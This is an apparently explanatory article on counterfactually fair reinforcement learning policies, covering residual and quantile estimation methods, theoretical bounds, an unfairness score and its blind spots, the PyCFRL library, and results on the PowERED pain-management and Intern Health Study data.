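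A patient in the group who reports 5 could be anywhere from the 50th to the 80th percentile. Outside the group, the 45th to 70th percentiles correspond to a report of 7, and higher percentiles correspond to 8. Had she been outside the group, she would therefore have reported 7 with probability two-thirds and 8 with probability one-third.

Zhang and colleagues' algorithm uses the highest rank that matches the report. With these exact distributions, that is the 80th percentile, which gives 8, the less likely answer. The conversion also isn't reversible. A patient outside the group who reports 8 gets the top rank, which corresponds to 6 inside the group, not 5. Smoothly fitted quantiles would hide these jumps, but we still wouldn't know the patient's rank any better.

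The residual method gives 7.15, which a patient can't enter on the keypad, because the group averages of 4.5 and 6.65 differ by 2.15. If the patient had been outside the group and entered 7, the method would have estimated her report inside the group as 4.85 instead of 5. The method can also produce values outside the scale. If the average gap between groups is 2 points, a patient in the group who reports 9 has a counterfactual report of 11 on a scale that ends at 10.

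### The augmented state

Once an analyst has estimated a person's state under every attribute value, a policy can use all of these states together. The *augmented state*, written S̃ₜ, lists them in a fixed order. At step 2 of the three-step example, it is (−0.4, 1.66), with the state for Z = 0 first regardless of the person's actual attribute value. The order is fixed because a list that always began with the actual state would reveal the attribute.

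Wang and colleagues' Theorem 1 states that a decision rule is counterfactually fair if it uses only the augmented states so far, the matching lists of rewards and the past actions. The proof relies on the test holding past actions fixed. The augmented states and reward lists depend only on those actions and the noise, and switching the sensitive attribute changes neither. Every input to the rule is therefore the same in both worlds, so the rule gives each action the same probability in both.

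The rule can combine the entries in any way. It could act when their average is at least 0, when the higher one is at least 1, or when the state for Z = 0 passes some threshold. FLAP reduces the list to one average, whereas here the learning algorithm can set the weight of each entry.

Wang and colleagues ask whether a fair policy outside this class could achieve a higher value. They don't prove an answer, but their assumptions imply that none could. A fair policy must give the same action probabilities for a person's actual history and each of her counterfactual histories. The augmented lists and past actions together identify exactly this set of histories, so restricting the search to policies that use only these inputs doesn't exclude any fair policy.

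For those willing to accept some unfairness in exchange for more reward, Wang and colleagues suggest a weighted combination of the fair policy and the full policy, which takes the sensitive attribute as an input. If software follows the full policy at random 10% of the time and the fair policy otherwise, each action's probability can differ between the two worlds by at most 10 percentage points at any step.

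All of this depends on correct lists. In the example with whole-number scores, the patient who is in the group and reports 5 gets the list (8, 5), where the first number is her report outside the group and the second is her report inside it. If she had been outside the group and reported 8, her list would have been (8, 6). A policy can respond differently to those two lists, so it can be unfair even though it uses only the estimated augmented state.

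### Why the best fair policy can be stationary

The per-step test involves a person's entire history, but the best fair policy may not need all of it. Wang and colleagues' Theorem 2 shows that if states and rewards follow the same equations every week, some *stationary* policy, which applies one fixed rule to the current augmented state, does as well as the best fair policy that uses the entire history.

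The reason is that each entry in the list moves forward by its own equation, with the same action and the same new noise:

next state under z = f(z, current state under z, action, U).

The next list therefore depends only on the current list, the action and new noise. This makes the augmented states an ordinary Markov decision process. A standard result is that such a process has a best policy that is stationary if it continues indefinitely and later rewards count for less.

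Using one rule for every week lets the learner pool data from all weeks. PowerED's 207 patients provide up to 2,277 transitions for learning that rule, compared with 207 per rule if each week needed its own. The theorem fits a 12-week programme only approximately, because an expensive action with delayed benefits is worth less when few weeks are left.

### Averaging the rewards

Wang and colleagues also replace each recorded reward with an average of the person's rewards under all attribute values, weighted by each group's share of the population:

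R̃ₜ = Σ P(Z = z) × (reward under z).

A policy learned from augmented states and the original rewards would still pass the counterfactual fairness test, but it might not be the best fair policy.

A fair policy's choice of action can't depend on which entry in the list is real. Under such a policy, the lists and actions are independent of Z, so each value of Z is as common among people with a given list as in the whole population. The expected reward from an action therefore equals the weighted average.

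Recorded data can give a different answer if the behaviour policy used the attribute. Suppose a live call raises the weekly reward by 1 for everyone. Members of group A have a reward of 3 with a recording and 4 with a live call. Members of group B under-report opioid use, so their rewards are 5 and 6. The groups are the same size, but the old software gave live calls to 20% of A and 80% of B. In the records, the average reward is 5.6 for live calls and 3.4 for recordings, which suggests that live calls add 2.2. Averaging each action's reward equally over the two groups gives 5 for live calls and 4 for recordings, and the correct difference of 1.

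The weights should match the population where the policy will be used. If 10% of a clinic's patients are in group B but 50% of the records are from group B, weights based on the records will produce a policy suited to the wrong population.

Averaging also shows where a fair policy loses reward. In Wang and colleagues' simulation, action 1 adds 0.5 + 0.7S − Z to the current reward. A person whose first noise value is −0.1 has the list (−0.4, 0.6), the values of S under Z = 0 and Z = 1, so action 1 adds 0.22 if Z = 0 and −0.08 if Z = 1. With groups of equal size, the average gain is 0.07, so a fair policy that maximizes only the current reward chooses action 1 for both values of Z. A policy that used Z would choose action 0 when Z = 1 and avoid the 0.08 loss.

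### Using the policy on new patients

The fixed rule needs only the current list, but computing that list requires more information. To estimate a patient's counterfactual pain this week, the system needs her counterfactual pain last week, her actual pain in both weeks, and the call she got. Wang and colleagues therefore have the policy store the previous list. A patient who joins halfway through without earlier records has no list to start from, and a week without pain reports interrupts the estimates because each list depends on the one before.

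The system also needs the patient's actual attribute, which determines which group's prediction to subtract or which distribution to rank her in. A clinic that doesn't record ethnicity can't use this kind of policy to make its decisions fair with respect to ethnicity. Errors in the recorded attribute also distort the estimates. If a clerk entered Z = 1 for the person in the three-step example, the system would compare her first state of 0.2 with an average of 0.7 instead of −0.3, and her list would be (−0.8, 0.2) instead of (0.2, 1.2).

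### Bounds on lost value and unfairness

Both the estimated lists and the learned policy contain errors. Both papers bound the effects of these errors mathematically for policies learned by *fitted Q iteration*. The algorithm estimates Q(s̃, a), the total future reward from taking action a in augmented state s̃ and acting as well as possible afterwards. It starts with an arbitrary guess. In each round, it adds each recorded reward to the discounted value of the best next action under the current guess, then fits a new Q to these totals. After the last round, the policy chooses the action with the highest Q.

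The lost value is the difference between the value of the best fair policy and that of the learned one. With high probability, Wang and colleagues' Theorem 3 limits it to

C·d·L·R·ε / [λ(λ − 4dLε)(1 − γ)³] + C·d·R·κ·log n / [λ√n·(1 − γ)³] + γᴮ·R / (1 − γ)².

The first term comes from errors in the lists, where ε is the largest error in any estimated state plus the largest error in any estimated reward. The second term comes from having only n person-steps of data, and the third from stopping after B rounds. R is the largest possible reward and γ is the discount factor. The model of Q uses d features of the state and action, L limits how fast those features change with the state, and λ measures how well the records cover different states and actions. C and κ are constants.

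This formula is more useful for showing which quantities affect the loss than for predicting its size. If each step's delay reduces a reward by a tenth, then γ = 0.9 and dividing by (1 − γ)³ multiplies the first two terms by 1,000, even though the total reward can't exceed 10R. The bound also applies only when ε is below λ/(4dL), so poor coverage of live calls, for instance, could make it unusable.

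For unfairness, Theorem 4 limits the average difference between the action probabilities in two worlds to

2^(α+1)·ξ^α + 2^α·(Lε)^α.

ξ is a limit on the error in Q, and α describes how rare near-ties between actions are. Near-ties matter because a small error changes the decision only when the best two actions have almost the same Q. With α = 1, halving both errors halves the bound, and with α = 2 it cuts the bound to a quarter. The proof adds two terms of this size, one for each world, so it supports a bound twice as large as the one stated. The factor of two doesn't affect how fast unfairness falls as the errors shrink.

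The errors shrink with more data only if the noise assumption is right. Under the flipped-coin model, both methods would estimate that switching Z leaves S unchanged, which is wrong by 1 for every person, however large the dataset. The theorems also assume that Q is linear in its features and that the person-steps are independent. Wang and colleagues' experiments use a neural network for Q, and 12 weeks of reports from one patient are not independent.

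A further weakness is that ε is one fixed number for all steps. Zhang and colleagues point out that errors can build up, because each counterfactual state is the starting point for the next. They replace ε with a limit that can change over time:

Mₜ = e + L·Mₜ₋₁,

where e is the error from fitting the quantiles and finding the person's rank, and L now also limits how strongly the next state depends on the current one. If the first step's limit is also e, the limit at the twelfth step is:

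| L | Limit on the error at step 12 |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.7e |
| 1.0 | 12e |
| 1.2 | 39.6e |

If L is below 1, old errors fade and the limit levels off. Otherwise, the limit keeps growing. The residual method passes errors along in the same way. In the three-step example, if it estimated the first counterfactual state 0.1 too high and made no other errors, its estimate of the second would be 0.08 too high and its estimate of the third 0.04 too high.

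Zhang and colleagues' bound on lost value has two added terms for errors that occur while the policy is in use:

2bL·(1 − γ^ω)/(1 − γ)·M + 2bL·γ^ω/(1 − γ)·D + twice Wang and colleagues' three terms, with δ in place of ε.

The constants in those three terms may differ. M is the largest value of Mₜ during the first ω steps, D is the greatest possible distance between two augmented states, b limits the coefficients in the model of Q, and δ is the combined limit on state and reward errors in the training records. The analyst can choose any ω. The bound uses the estimated errors up to step ω and the worst possible error after it, which counts for less because later rewards are discounted more. With γ = 0.9, γ^ω first falls below 1% at ω = 44, and if L is above 1, M may be very large by then.

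Their bound on unfairness applies to each step separately:

average difference at step t ≤ O(ξ^α) + O((bLδₜ)^α) + √2·(p + η).

O(·) means "at most a constant times", and the average is also over the datasets the analyst might have drawn. In this version, ξ depends on δ instead of ε. δₜ is the combined limit on state and reward errors up to step t. p is the probability that the errors in the training records are too large for the theory to apply, and η is a small allowance for unlucky data. Because δₜ never decreases with t, the guarantee is strongest in a patient's first week and may be much weaker by her twelfth.

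## How a policy's unfairness is measured

A clinic can't use the theoretical bounds on unfairness to learn how unfair its own policy is, because the bounds contain constants it has no way of finding out. To measure a policy's unfairness, Wang and colleagues propose an *unfairness score* from 0 to 1, which they call the CF metric. For each person at each step, an auditor works out which action the policy would take under each of two values of the sensitive attribute. The score is the share of these person-steps at which the two actions differ. If the attribute has more than two values, the auditor does this for every pair of values and reports the highest share.

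### Calculating the score

As a formula, the score is

max over z and z′ of (1/NT) Σᵢ Σₜ I(Aₜ(Z←z′, Ūₜ(hᵢₜ)) ≠ Aₜ(Z←z, Ūₜ(hᵢₜ))).

There are N people and T steps, hᵢₜ is person i's history at step t, and I(·) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Past actions stay fixed, as in the definition.

The table below shows which actions the rule from the three-step example takes for three people. The rule takes action 1 whenever the state is at least 0. Person A is the one from that example. Person B also has Z = 0, with noise values of −0.2, 0.3 and 1.2. Person C has Z = 1, with noise values of −1, 0 and 0.5. Each cell gives the action with Z = 0, then the action with Z = 1.

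| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Steps that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 2 |
| Person B | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| Person C | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |

The actions differ at five of the nine person-steps, so the score is 5/9, or 0.56.

With more than two attribute values, the score can be lower than the share of person-steps at which the policy is unfair. Suppose education has three levels, and at 30% of person-steps one level would lead to a different action from the other two. If each level is the odd one out equally often, each pair of levels differs at only 20% of person-steps. The score is then 0.20, even though switching to some other education level would change the action at 30% of person-steps.

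### What the average leaves out

The definition requires a policy to be fair at every step, but the score averages over steps. Suppose that in one week of a 12-week programme, changing the sensitive attribute would reverse the action a policy chooses for every patient, and that the policy is fair in the other 11 weeks. It scores 1/12, or 0.083. A policy that is unfair in this way to the same one in 12 patients every week gets the same score. The first policy probably has a fault in one decision rule, which a programmer could find and fix.

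The score also counts all differences between actions equally. In PowerED, getting a short recording instead of a long one would add as much to the score as getting a recording instead of a counsellor. The score also doesn't show whether the differences favour one group. If switching ethnicity changes 10% of calls, the score is 0.10 whether the same group loses a counsellor every time or the two groups lose out equally often.

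When one group is small, most of the comparisons concern the other group. At most 10 of the 207 PowerED patients in the reanalysis were Hispanic. If the sensitive attribute is being Hispanic, at least 95% of the comparisons concern what would have happened to a non-Hispanic patient if she had been Hispanic. The Hispanic patients' comparisons could add no more than 0.048 to the score, even if the policy treated all ten unfairly every week.

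A score of 0 doesn't prove that a policy is fair, because the score is computed only from histories in the sample and the definition applies to every history that can arise.

### Policies that choose at random

The definition compares the probabilities of actions, while the score compares the actions themselves. This distinction doesn't matter for a policy that always takes the same action in the same situation, as policies learned by fitted Q iteration normally do, but it matters a lot for a policy that picks actions at random.

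A policy that chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin is perfectly fair because it ignores the patient. But if the auditor tosses the coin separately for the actual and counterfactual worlds, the actions will differ half the time and the policy will score 0.5. With three equally likely actions, it would score 0.67. Wang and colleagues correctly give the random policy a score of 0, but a calculation from drawn actions produces that score only if both worlds share the same random draw.

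The two worlds can easily share a draw if, as in the earlier example, the software assigns a live call whenever a random number between 0 and 1 is below the patient's chance of one. With chances of 20% and 60% in the two worlds, the actions differ 40% of the time, which is the gap between the probabilities. With separate draws, they would differ 56% of the time. PyCFRL's *Evaluation*, in the documentation for the Python library introduced earlier, describes random numbers of this kind but doesn't state that both worlds use the same ones.

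With three actions, the score can depend on the order in which a programmer listed them, even when both worlds use the same random draw. Suppose a patient's chances of a short recording, a long recording and a live call are 40%, 30% and 30% in one world and 30%, 30% and 40% in the other. If the software assigns the lowest numbers to short recordings, the next to long recordings and the highest to live calls, the actions differ for draws from 0.3 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 0.7, or 20% of the time. If it puts live calls in the middle, they differ only 10% of the time.

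Comparing the probabilities directly avoids this problem. A standard measure is the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. Here it is (0.10 + 0 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.10, regardless of the order of the actions.

The theorems on unfairness use a different distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences in action probabilities. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the quantile method, bound its average at each step. For a policy that never chooses at random, this distance is √2 when the actions differ and 0 when they agree. The average distance at a step, divided by √2, is then the share of people whose action changes there, so the theorems also bound the score for such policies, up to a factor of √2.

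### More informative measures

An auditor who has made the comparisons for the score can learn much more from them with almost no extra work. The measures suggested here go beyond the score that Wang and colleagues define.

The simplest measure is a separate score for each step. In the table above, these scores are 0.33, 0.67 and 0.67. For the policy that reverses everyone's action in one week, the score would be 1 in that week and 0 in the others, which would make the fault obvious. The highest score, called the *worst-step score*, fits the definition of fairness better than the average does, because a policy is fair only if it passes at every step. The worst-step score needs a margin of error, though, because with few patients the worst of 12 weeks will look bad partly by chance.

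A score for each person would distinguish the policy that treats the same one patient in 12 unfairly every week from the one that treats everybody unfairly once. The score could be the fraction of steps at which the actions differ, which in the table is two-thirds for persons A and B and one-third for person C. For policies that choose actions at random, the auditor can replace the count of differing actions throughout with the total variation distance between the two action distributions.

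Finally, a table of which action replaced which would recover the direction of each change. For PowERED, the most important entries would be how often switching a patient's ethnicity gave her a counsellor and how often it took one away, reported separately by patients' actual ethnic group.

### Where the counterfactual actions come from

The formula requires each person's action in a world that didn't happen. Researchers have obtained these actions in three settings.

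With a known simulator, researchers write the equations and draw the noise themselves, so they can run each simulated person through the equations once for every attribute value. Wang et al. and Zhang et al. both test policies this way on 10,000 simulated people over 20 steps. The counterfactual states are exact, so the only error comes from sampling. For a true score of 0.10, the standard error with 10,000 people is at most 0.003. A good score shows that a method works when people behave as the equations specify, but it doesn't show whether real patients behave that way.

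**A simulator fitted to real data.** The researchers estimate equations from real patients' records and use them to generate artificial records. They then learn policies from the artificial records and test them in the same simulator. Both research teams did this with PowERED. The states are more realistic than in an invented environment, and the counterfactuals are still exact within the simulator. But many causal models fit the same records, and the simulator uses only one. If it adds the same noise for every patient group, for example, it satisfies the residual method's main assumption, so the method will do well there even if it would fail on the real patients.

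In the setting closest to an actual audit, the records come from real people, and the auditor estimates only their counterfactual states, meaning the states they would have had with another attribute value. This is also the only setting in which nobody knows the right answer, even for artificial patients.

### When the policy and the audit share an error

A fair policy estimates the states each person would have under every value of the sensitive attribute, and it chooses actions using all of those estimates. An audit on real records also has to estimate these states. If the audit and the policy use the same model to do so, the policy can pass the audit no matter how wrong the model is.

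The residual method shows why. Suppose a person has Z = 0 and state s, and the model predicts an average of μ₀ for her with Z = 0 and μ₁ with Z = 1. The policy puts her counterfactual state at s − μ₀ + μ₁ and uses the list

(s, s − μ₀ + μ₁).

To audit the policy, an auditor switches her attribute to 1 and changes her state to s − μ₀ + μ₁. The policy then subtracts μ₁ and adds μ₀, which gives s again. Its list is the same as before, so it takes the same action. This happens for every person at every step, whatever the true equations are, so the score is 0 by construction.

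The true score can be as high as 1. For example, in the model from the first section where patients outside a group report pain of 6 + U and patients inside it report 4 − U, the residual method switches a patient's group by adding or subtracting 2. Suppose a policy assigns a live call when the average of the two reports in the list is at least 5.

| Patient with U = −1 | Report | List (outside, inside) | Average | Call |
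|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual world, inside the group | 5 | (7, 5) | 6 | live |
| Counterfactual world according to the audit | 7 | (7, 5) | 6 | live |
| True counterfactual world | 5 | (5, 3) | 4 | recording |

The audit finds no unfairness, but switching the attribute would actually have given the patient a recording. The average is 5 − U for someone inside the group and 5 + U for someone outside it, so switching the attribute reverses the decision for everyone whose U isn't zero. The policy's estimated score is 0 and its true score is 1, and no amount of data on pain reports could reveal the error.

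Zhang and colleagues calculate their real-data scores with counterfactual states estimated by their own quantile method, and they note that the accuracy of the scores depends on the quality of those estimates. Using these states also gives the quantile method an advantage over its competitors, because the audit and the method share the same assumption about noise. Wang and colleagues use a fitted generative model on the real records, so their scores also depend on a model of the patients.

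In practice, policies of this kind rarely score exactly 0, because researchers often fit the two models to different people or with different methods. The score then reflects how much the models disagree. Disagreement is a sign of estimation error, but two models that share a wrong assumption can agree closely.

Errors in the audit can also make a fair policy look unfair. Suppose ethnicity has no effect on pain, and a fair rule assigns a live call to anyone whose pain is above average. If the audit model wrongly estimates that the groups differ by a tenth of a standard deviation, it will reverse the decision for patients just on one side of the threshold, or about 4% of patients if pain follows a normal distribution. When a group has only ten members, the standard error of its average is about a third of a standard deviation, and an error of that size would produce a score of about 0.12 in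 the first week. These errors don't cancel out, because a reversed decision adds to the score whether the patient gains or loses a call.

Fitting the audit model to people whose records weren't used to learn the policy would remove one source of shared error. Auditing the same policy under several assumptions about noise would be more informative. For instance, if noise is twice as large in one group, auditors can detect this from the spread of the reports with the quantile method. An audit based on that method could then expose a policy that relies on the residual method. Auditors can't rule out the model with the reversed sign this way, because it fits the data equally well. They can only report that the score would be 0 under one model and 1 under the other.

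### Measuring policy value

A policy can easily get a low unfairness score by choosing actions at random, so researchers report the score together with the policy's value. In a simulator, they can measure this value by running the policy and adding up the discounted rewards. With recorded data, they need to estimate it from data collected under a different policy.

*Fitted Q evaluation* does this by slightly changing fitted Q iteration, the learning algorithm described in the last section. It adds each recorded reward to the discounted value of the action that the policy being tested would take next, rather than the value of the best next action.

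Suppose a patient's recorded reward is 4, and from her next state the current guess is 32 for a recording and 30 for a live call. The policy being tested would assign a live call. If each week's delay reduces a reward by a tenth, fitted Q iteration uses the higher guess, so its new target is 4 + 0.9 × 32 = 32.8. Fitted Q evaluation uses the guess for the policy's action, so its target is 4 + 0.9 × 30 = 31. After enough rounds, averaging fitted Q evaluation's estimates over patients' first states and the policy's first actions gives the policy's value. If the policy uses augmented states, the estimates must use them too, because the patient's actual state alone doesn't determine what the policy will do.

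This method doesn't require a model of how patients' states change, but it requires records of similar actions in similar states. If PowERED rarely gave live calls to patients with mild pain, the estimated value of a policy that often gives them such calls would be mostly extrapolation. Any errors in the rewards also affect the results. A policy that led patients to report less opioid use without reducing their actual use would look better than it was.

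Values from fitted Q evaluation and from the simulations aren't directly comparable because they cover different lengths of time. With a constant reward of 6 a week, fitted Q evaluation approaches a value of 60 after many rounds, which is what the reward is worth if it continues forever. Over the 20 steps of the simulations, the same reward is worth only 52.7.

### The PyCFRL library

PyCFRL puts these tools in one package, and its *Example Workflows* describes one procedure for synthetic data and another for real data. With synthetic data, the software runs the policy in an environment with known equations. With real data, it fits a simulated environment to the records, uses that environment to calculate the unfairness score, and estimates the policy's value by fitted Q evaluation.

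PyCFRL's function evaluate_fairness_through_model scores a policy on real data. It takes the recorded attributes, states and actions, estimates what would have happened to each person under other attribute values, and applies the formula above. Its description doesn't specify whether the recorded past actions stay fixed in those counterfactual histories. They probably do, since the function takes the recorded actions as an input and the description cites the formula from Wang and colleagues, whose definition fixes them. But the choice can change the score, so users should check the code. In the earlier example, the new rule with a threshold of 2 scores 0 for person A if her past actions are fixed, but 1/3 if they can change and the old rule chose them.

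The library's method for constructing fair policies assumes additive noise, and every person in the data must have the same number of steps. In a trial where some patients drop out, researchers would have to exclude them, shorten everyone's records or fill in the missing weeks. If they exclude the dropouts, the score will cover only the patients who stayed.

In the October 2025 version of the PyCFRL paper, Zhang and colleagues demonstrate the library on 500 simulated people over 10 steps. The sensitive attribute has two values, the state is a single number, and the behaviour policy chose between two actions at random. They learned policies from 400 of the people and tested them on the other 100. The *unaware policy* leaves out the sensitive attribute, which the full policy takes as an input. The fair policy uses augmented states from the residual method.

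| Policy | Unfairness score | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | −1.444 |
| Full | 0.407 | 8.606 |
| Unaware | 0.446 | 8.588 |
| Fair | 0.042 | 7.358 |

Leaving out the sensitive attribute didn't make the policy fairer. The unaware policy's unfairness score was slightly higher than the full policy's, although with 100 test subjects the difference may be due to chance. The fair policy would have acted differently at about 42 of 1,000 person-steps, compared with more than 400 for the other two learned policies. The full policy's value was 10.05 higher than the random policy's, and the fair policy achieved 88% of that gain.

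Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining 0.042 to estimation error, noting that the score would be exactly 0 if the policy had access to the true equations. But the error could be in the policy's model, the audit model, or both. The two models are also not independent, because the audit model was fitted to data from all 500 people, including the 400 whose records the policy learned from.

This example could have tested the audit's accuracy, because the data came from known equations. The demonstration treats those equations as unknown to show how the library would handle real records. Running the same four policies through the true equations would have given their true scores, which could have been compared with the audit's estimates. The version Zhang and colleagues published in August 2026 omits the numbers and refers readers to the documentation for worked examples.

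## What the experiments found

Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both ran the check that the PyCFRL demonstration left out. They scored policies on simulated people, using the invented equations that generated those people's data. They also scored policies on real people's records and in simulators fitted to those records. The corrected policies did well with the invented equations, but the results from real records are much harder to interpret.

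### Simulated people

Wang and colleagues used linear and non-linear equations and learned policies from 100 to 2,000 simulated people over 10 steps. They repeated each test with 100 random seeds and separately varied how strongly the attribute affected states and rewards. The residual method kept unfairness low in these tests.

Zhang and colleagues compared more methods in the environment behind the three-step example, where noise is additive, using 20 steps and 50 seeds. Two of these methods were designed for single decisions. One is the rank-preserving version of FLAP, applied afresh at each step. The other, called *Q-averaging* here, adapts a 2023 method by Wang, Sridhar and Blei. It takes the full policy's estimate of the future reward from each action and averages it over all attribute values and the person's estimated states under each.

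The residual and quantile methods had similar unfairness scores, well below those of the full and unaware policies. FLAP and Q-averaging fell in between, because neither accounts for the attribute's effects on earlier states. The quantile method's average score fell by a factor of about three, from 0.037 with records of 100 people to 0.011 with records of 1,000. The error of an average shrinks by roughly the same factor when the sample is ten times larger.

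In a second environment, Zhang and colleagues made the noise non-additive by taking a cube root:

state = (effects of the attribute, past state and action + noise)^(1/3).

If the effects add up to 0, noise of 1 raises the state from 0 to 1. If they add up to 7, the same noise raises it only from 1.91 to 2. The residual method assumes these two increases are equal. The quantile method only needs people to stay in the same order, which a cube root never changes.

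Here the quantile method was fairer than every policy except the random one, scoring 0.044 with 500 people and 0.038 with 1,000. The residual method was less fair and earned less reward. Its results also varied widely between seeds, which is a problem for a clinic that has only one dataset and can't average over 50. When Zhang and colleagues strengthened the attribute's effect, the quantile method stayed relatively fair. They got similar results with *conservative Q-learning*, an algorithm that lowers its estimates for actions the records don't support well.

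In the main tests, the correction methods had extra data that a clinic might not have. Zhang and colleagues estimated the corrections from one simulated dataset and learned the policy from another of the same size, so a result "with 500 people" used 1,000 sets of records.

The quantile method's results also depend on how the analyst estimates the quantiles. In the cube-root environment with 500 people, a grid of nine quantiles gave a score of 0.085, compared with 0.046 for 49 quantiles and 0.043 for 499. With 1,000 people, ordinary quantile regression did better than the best neural network (0.038 compared with 0.059), even though the regression's equations had the wrong shape for this environment. The quantile method took about 22% more processor time than learning the full policy, and the residual method took 29% more. The heavier computation that Zhang and colleagues expect from quantiles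 didn't appear in this small problem.

### Longer sequences, more variables and broken assumptions

Errors in counterfactual states can build up over time, so Zhang and colleagues tested sequences of 10 to 100 steps. The quantile method's score fell slightly as the sequences got longer. The researchers suggest that longer sequences provide more transitions for estimating the quantiles, which may outweigh the accumulated error.

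This is encouraging, but the environments may have kept errors small. In the environment for the three-step example, the next state depends on the current one with a weight of at most 0.8, so old errors fade. A test with a weight above 1 would show whether errors build up as the theory allows.

Another test had 20 state variables and two sensitive attributes. The quantile method needed more data to reach a relatively low score, and Zhang and colleagues used up to 5,000 people. The residual method did about as well even though the noise was again inside a cube root, so a failed assumption doesn't always make it worse than the quantile method.

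Zhang and colleagues also tested the quantile method when its assumptions were violated, using 500 people and 20 steps. In two environments, a single noise number could no longer summarise everything that affected a state. In two others, more noise could lower a state instead of raising it. As the violations grew, the method's scores either rose mildly or stayed at about 0.1 or below, and they remained among the lowest of any method except random choice.

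Some of these violations are smaller than they sound. One environment multiplies the noise by

1 − 0.5u|S|,

where S is the current state and u sets the size of the violation. The noise changes direction only for people whose state is more than 2/u from zero. At u = 0.5 that means a state beyond 4 or −4, which almost nobody has at the first step. At u = 2, the largest value tested, it means a state beyond 1 or −1, which applies to more than a third of people at the first step.

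In the other environment of this type, when the violation is large, higher noise values lower the state for nearly everyone. Ranks still carry over because the order reverses in both groups. None of the tests reversed the noise's effect for everyone in one group and no one in the other. That reversal occurs in the toy pain model, where both methods give the wrong answer.

### The PowERED records

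In their PowERED analyses, both research teams divided each sensitive attribute into two categories. Zhang and colleagues learned from a random 80% of patients, tested on the other 20%, and repeated this with 50 seeds. Their average unfairness scores were:

| Policy | Education | Ethnicity | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Full | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
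| Unaware | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| FLAP, by rank | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Q-averaging | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Residual method | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Quantile method | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

For ethnicity, a score of 0.46 means that switching the attribute would change about five and a half of a patient's 12 calls. The switch would change about two calls under the unaware policy and just over one under the quantile method.

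Leaving the attribute out removed most of the measured unfairness here, unlike in the PyCFRL example, where it didn't help at all. For sex, the score fell from 0.66 to 0.06, and every correction method did worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that sex may have little connection with reported pain in these data, so the corrections introduced more error than they removed.

The quantile method's scores are also similar across the four attributes, from 0.09 to 0.11. They would probably vary more if they mainly measured unfairness left over from each attribute's effect on pain. They may instead reflect estimation error from having so few patients.

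Each test group had only about 41 patients. If the two ethnic categories are Hispanic and non-Hispanic, a typical test group had at most two Hispanic patients. The standard deviations across seeds were 0.02 to 0.05 for every learned policy except the full one, but all 50 seeds reused the same 207 patients, so these figures understate how much the scores might change with a new group of patients.

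### Why the two papers' scores can't be compared

Wang and colleagues' earlier analysis used the same records and 10 seeds. For ethnicity, the results were:

| Policy | Wang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Unaware | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Residual method | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Quantile method | not tested | 0.10 |

The earlier scores come from the second version of Wang and colleagues' paper, dated 14 January 2025, which is the version Zhang and colleagues cite.

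The full and unaware policies involve no correction, but their scores still changed between the papers. The two teams trained the policies separately and, more importantly, estimated the counterfactual states differently. Wang and colleagues used a fitted model with normally distributed noise. Zhang and colleagues used their own quantile method, fitted to all 207 patients, including those in the test group. A difference of 0.06 between scores in the two columns could come from the audit alone.

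Comparisons within a column are safer, but the two columns still disagree. The residual method was fairer than the unaware policy in the first audit and about equal to it in the second. In each paper, the team's own new method had the lowest score apart from random choice. The second audit makes the same assumption about noise as the quantile method, and the first probably suits the residual method better than the second.

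### A simulator fitted to PowERED

Both teams also fitted simulators to the PowERED records and generated 1,000 artificial patients to learn from. Here the counterfactual states are exact. Zhang and colleagues tested their policies on 10,000 further artificial patients, again with 50 seeds:

| Policy | Education | Ethnicity | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.280 | 0.288 | 0.505 | 0.575 |
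| Unaware | 0.168 | 0.083 | 0.118 | 0.155 |
| FLAP, by rank | 0.151 | 0.053 | 0.119 | 0.129 |
| Q-averaging | 0.151 | 0.064 | 0.112 | 0.120 |
| Residual method | 0.133 | 0.125 | 0.117 | 0.140 |
| Quantile method | 0.109 | 0.091 | 0.099 | 0.113 |

The quantile method had the lowest score for education, sex and age, though its lead over the next-best method was only 0.007 to 0.024. For ethnicity, the ranking was almost the reverse of the one from the real records. FLAP moved from joint last to first among the methods that don't use the attribute directly, and the quantile method fell behind the unaware policy.

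There are at least two explanations. The simulator may understate ethnicity's real effect because it learned from few patients in the smaller group, or the audit of the real records may have favoured the quantile method because the two share a model. The published results aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, so the quantile method's score of 0.10 for ethnicity on the real records is weak evidence that it would treat ethnic groups more fairly than simpler methods.

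### The Intern Health Study

Zhang and colleagues' other dataset comes from the Intern Health Study, a trial of phone notifications meant to improve the mental well-being of newly qualified American doctors. It was a *micro-randomised trial*, meaning that researchers randomised each participant repeatedly. The dataset covers 1,565 interns over 26 weeks. Each week, the action is whether to send a notification, and the state consists of the intern's step count, sleep and mood score. The reward is the next week's mood score, and the sensitive attribute is sex.

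The larger dataset allowed a cleaner audit than PowERED's. Zhang and colleagues used 40% of the interns to learn policies, another 40% to fit the audit model and the remaining 20% to test. The audit still used the quantile method's assumption about noise, but the policies and the audit no longer learned from the same people. The table shows the scores on the real records and in a simulator fitted to them:

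| Policy | Real records | Fitted simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Full | 0.14 | 0.310 |
| Unaware | 0.07 | 0.096 |
| FLAP, by rank | 0.06 | 0.017 |
| Q-averaging | 0.06 | 0.019 |
| Residual method | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| Quantile method | 0.06 | 0.039 |

On the real records, correcting for sex made little difference once a policy had stopped using it as an input. Zhang and colleagues think sex may be only weakly related to the interns' mood, sleep and steps. In the simulator, every correction reduced unfairness, but the quantile method left more than twice as much as FLAP, Q-averaging or the residual method. Part of the gap may come from the neural network used to estimate the quantiles, which had also done worse than ordinary regression in the synthetic tests.

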